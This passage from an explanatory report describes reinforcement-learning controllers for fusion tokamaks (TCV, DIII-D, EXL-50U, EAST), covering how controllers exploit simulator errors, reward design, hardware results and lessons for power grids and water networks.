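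Stopping a run is a strong deterrent, as an invented example shows. Suppose perfect control earns 100 points per second, and a controller earns 90 points in a one-second run but could earn 95 by passing through a badly modelled region. If the program stops the run there after half a second, the controller gets at most 50 points, minus the penalty. The search therefore favours controllers that avoid the region, whether or not the extra 5 points were real.

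MOPO and MOReL estimate the model's uncertainty to find regions where it may be wrong, whereas Degrave and colleagues relied on what engineers already knew about the machine. Their method doesn't depend on an estimate that could be misleading, but it doesn't protect against errors that nobody has noticed.

### The shots on TCV

In each experiment, or shot, TCV's standard controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the learned one. The first test was a sequence of basic tasks: raising the current, stretching the plasma, moving it by 10 cm, changing the form of its boundary and preparing for shutdown. The team considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes (kA) in current and 2 cm in shape reasonable. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which the team calculated after each shot:

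| Plasma | Current error (kA) | Shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Nearly twice as tall as wide | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Reversed D shape ("negative triangularity") | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake" | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A snowflake has two X-points close together. X-points are places where the magnetic boundary crosses itself. The controller brought them from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm apart, following their planned positions with an error of 3.7 cm. In another shot, it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the planned 200 milliseconds.

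The team inferred the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, using a method that typically agrees with camera images to within about 1 cm, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much. They also ran the controller for the heated plasma in a shot without heating. It performed similarly in both shots until the heating began in one of them. This was only one repeat, and the paper presents the shots as demonstrations, not as a success rate over all attempts. The controllers combined several safeguards, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

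When the reward covered only position and current, the controller made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. This solution relies on real physics, although it might look like an exploit.

### When better simulated scores stopped helping

In a follow-up on the same tokamak, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) tried to make the controllers more accurate and quicker to train. They report that FGE typically needs about two seconds of computing for each control step during training, so a one-second shot takes more than five hours to simulate. They split a task into three parts and trained on each part in different copies of the simulator, which cut training from about 40 hours to 10.

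Splitting the task into parts created a new error that the search could exploit. Coil currents are reset at the start of each part, so a controller could push the coils too hard near the end of one part without the effects carrying over into the next. To prevent this, some copies of the simulator ran the whole task, and a shot on the TCV tokamak showed no sign of the problem.

To improve accuracy, the team made the reward stricter. The old reward gave full marks once the shape error fell below half a centimetre, while the new one kept rewarding smaller errors all the way to zero. They tested the result on a simple task, holding a plasma's shape for one second:

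| Controller | Error in simulation (cm) | Error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Updated training, old reward | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Updated training, stricter reward | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The update improved both scores. The stricter reward then halved the simulated error but raised the real one by almost a quarter, so the last two controllers form a reversed pair, as the motor gains of 0.5 and 1 did. However, the table compares single shots, and the difference on TCV is less than 2 mm, so it could be due to chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training and that the controller trained with the stricter reward handled this less well. Its error was low at first and grew during the shot, which fits their explanation. They conclude that reducing the simulated error further had little benefit in this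 case.

A stricter reward reduced the error in the snowflake's X-point positions from 3.66 cm in an earlier TCV shot to 1.74 cm, although the simulated error was only 0.27 cm. But the plasma began to oscillate vertically, the oscillations grew, and 0.58 seconds after the handover the plasma suddenly collapsed, which is called a disruption. The 1.74 cm figure covers only the time before the collapse.

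Tracey and colleagues also wanted to remove a lasting error in the plasma current, for which the controller needed information about past errors. A network with memory could track these errors, but they thought it was more likely to overfit to the simulator. Instead, they calculated the average past error separately and gave it to the controller as an extra input, which greatly reduced the lasting error in simulation.

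### Avoiding an instability with a learned model

FGE uses physical equations, but some instabilities take too long to calculate that way. One is the tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, letting energy escape and often causing a disruption. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained a controller for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego on a neural network fitted to past experiments. The network predicts the plasma's pressure 25 milliseconds ahead and its "tearability", a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of tearing.

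The controller sets the total power of the heating beams and the shape of the upper part of the plasma. If β is the predicted pressure (on a normalized scale), T the tearability and k a chosen threshold, its reward is

- β, if T is below k
- k − T, otherwise.

The controller is therefore rewarded for high pressure only while the predicted risk is acceptable. Every training example started from a recorded plasma and covered only one prediction step, so errors couldn't build up. The team also limited the beam power and shape to ranges that suited the experiment.

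The plasma lasted until the planned end of the shot with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, but disrupted with the most cautious threshold, 0.2. Operators had set a minimum beam power for a separate reason, and the training didn't include this limit. When the risk rose, the controller couldn't reduce the power because it was already at the minimum. This was more likely with the low threshold, which often drove the power down to the limit.

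Another shot under the learned controller disrupted after the plasma current failed for an unrelated reason. Earlier in the session, all but one of the shots without effective learned control had disrupted. This comparison is encouraging but covers only a few shots. Seo and colleagues also report that tearability stayed below 0.5 in one of the successful shots, but they calculated it with the same network used to train the controller. If the controller had exploited an error in that network, the calculated risk would have been low anyway, so the plasma's survival is better evidence.

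### Hardware trials in 2025 and 2026

Later trials on DIII-D revealed a gap in the simulator. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, trained their first shape controllers in a simulator without external heating. They started each run at a random temperature, but the plasma always cooled from there. On the real tokamak, errors in the plasma's shape and position grew with its pressure, apparently because random starting temperatures couldn't make up for the missing heating.

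For a second set of controllers, the team used measured temperature and density profiles, scaled them by a random factor and held them constant during each run. These controllers performed equally well at every pressure tested. Over 11 shots, one of them kept the average shape error below 1.2 cm in most cases, although the height of the X-point was typically off by about 4 cm. Subbotin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to differences between the simulator and the real plasma.

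In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a vertical position controller in more than ten shots. In seven shots that they describe as representative, the average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as with the existing controller, and the coils had to work less. In simulation, adding an integral term, which strengthens the correction for as long as an error persists, made the controller more robust to mismatch.

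Other groups have tested learned models on hardware for different tasks. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) addresses rampdown, the phase in which operators safely end a plasma. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports shape control on the MAST Upgrade tokamak using neural networks but no reinforcement learning.

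Without such trials, it can be hard to tell a good strategy from an exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation to grow a small plasma to full size in EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The reward includes a large bonus once the plasma detaches from the wall. Just before this happens, nearly all the trained versions stretch the plasma much faster than planned. Adishchev and colleagues argue that this makes the transition smoother and more stable. They may be right, but the manoeuvre could also work better in the simulator than it would in EAST.

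### What a grid or water network would lack

The tokamak teams had several advantages that operators of power grids or water networks would lack. The comparison is this report's inference and doesn't come from the fusion papers.

The TCV team knew where its simulator was unreliable and could keep the controller away from those conditions. Grid engineers also know some of their models' weak points, such as how air conditioners behave after a short circuit. But an emergency controller can't avoid those conditions, because its job is to handle them. The 1996 outage also showed that serious errors in a grid model can go unnoticed until the grid fails.

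Shots on TCV last one or two seconds, start from a plasma that a standard controller has prepared, and end at a planned time. A grid controller would run continuously, for 31.5 million seconds a year, while demand, weather and equipment change. In a water network, a small error in the predicted flow might take hours to empty a tank, so a short trial might not reveal the error.

The TCV team could also risk losing a plasma, which would be too dangerous on some other tokamaks. Seo and colleagues warn that a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER. For machines like that, Degrave and colleagues recommend a protective system, such as a simpler controller that can take over. A grid or water network would need such a system from the first trial, because a failure could cut off customers.

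Finally, the fusion teams could change the simulator, retrain the controller and test it again under the conditions that had caused problems. A water utility could try a new pumping schedule on a quiet night, but it wouldn't deliberately burst a main at peak demand to test the controller.
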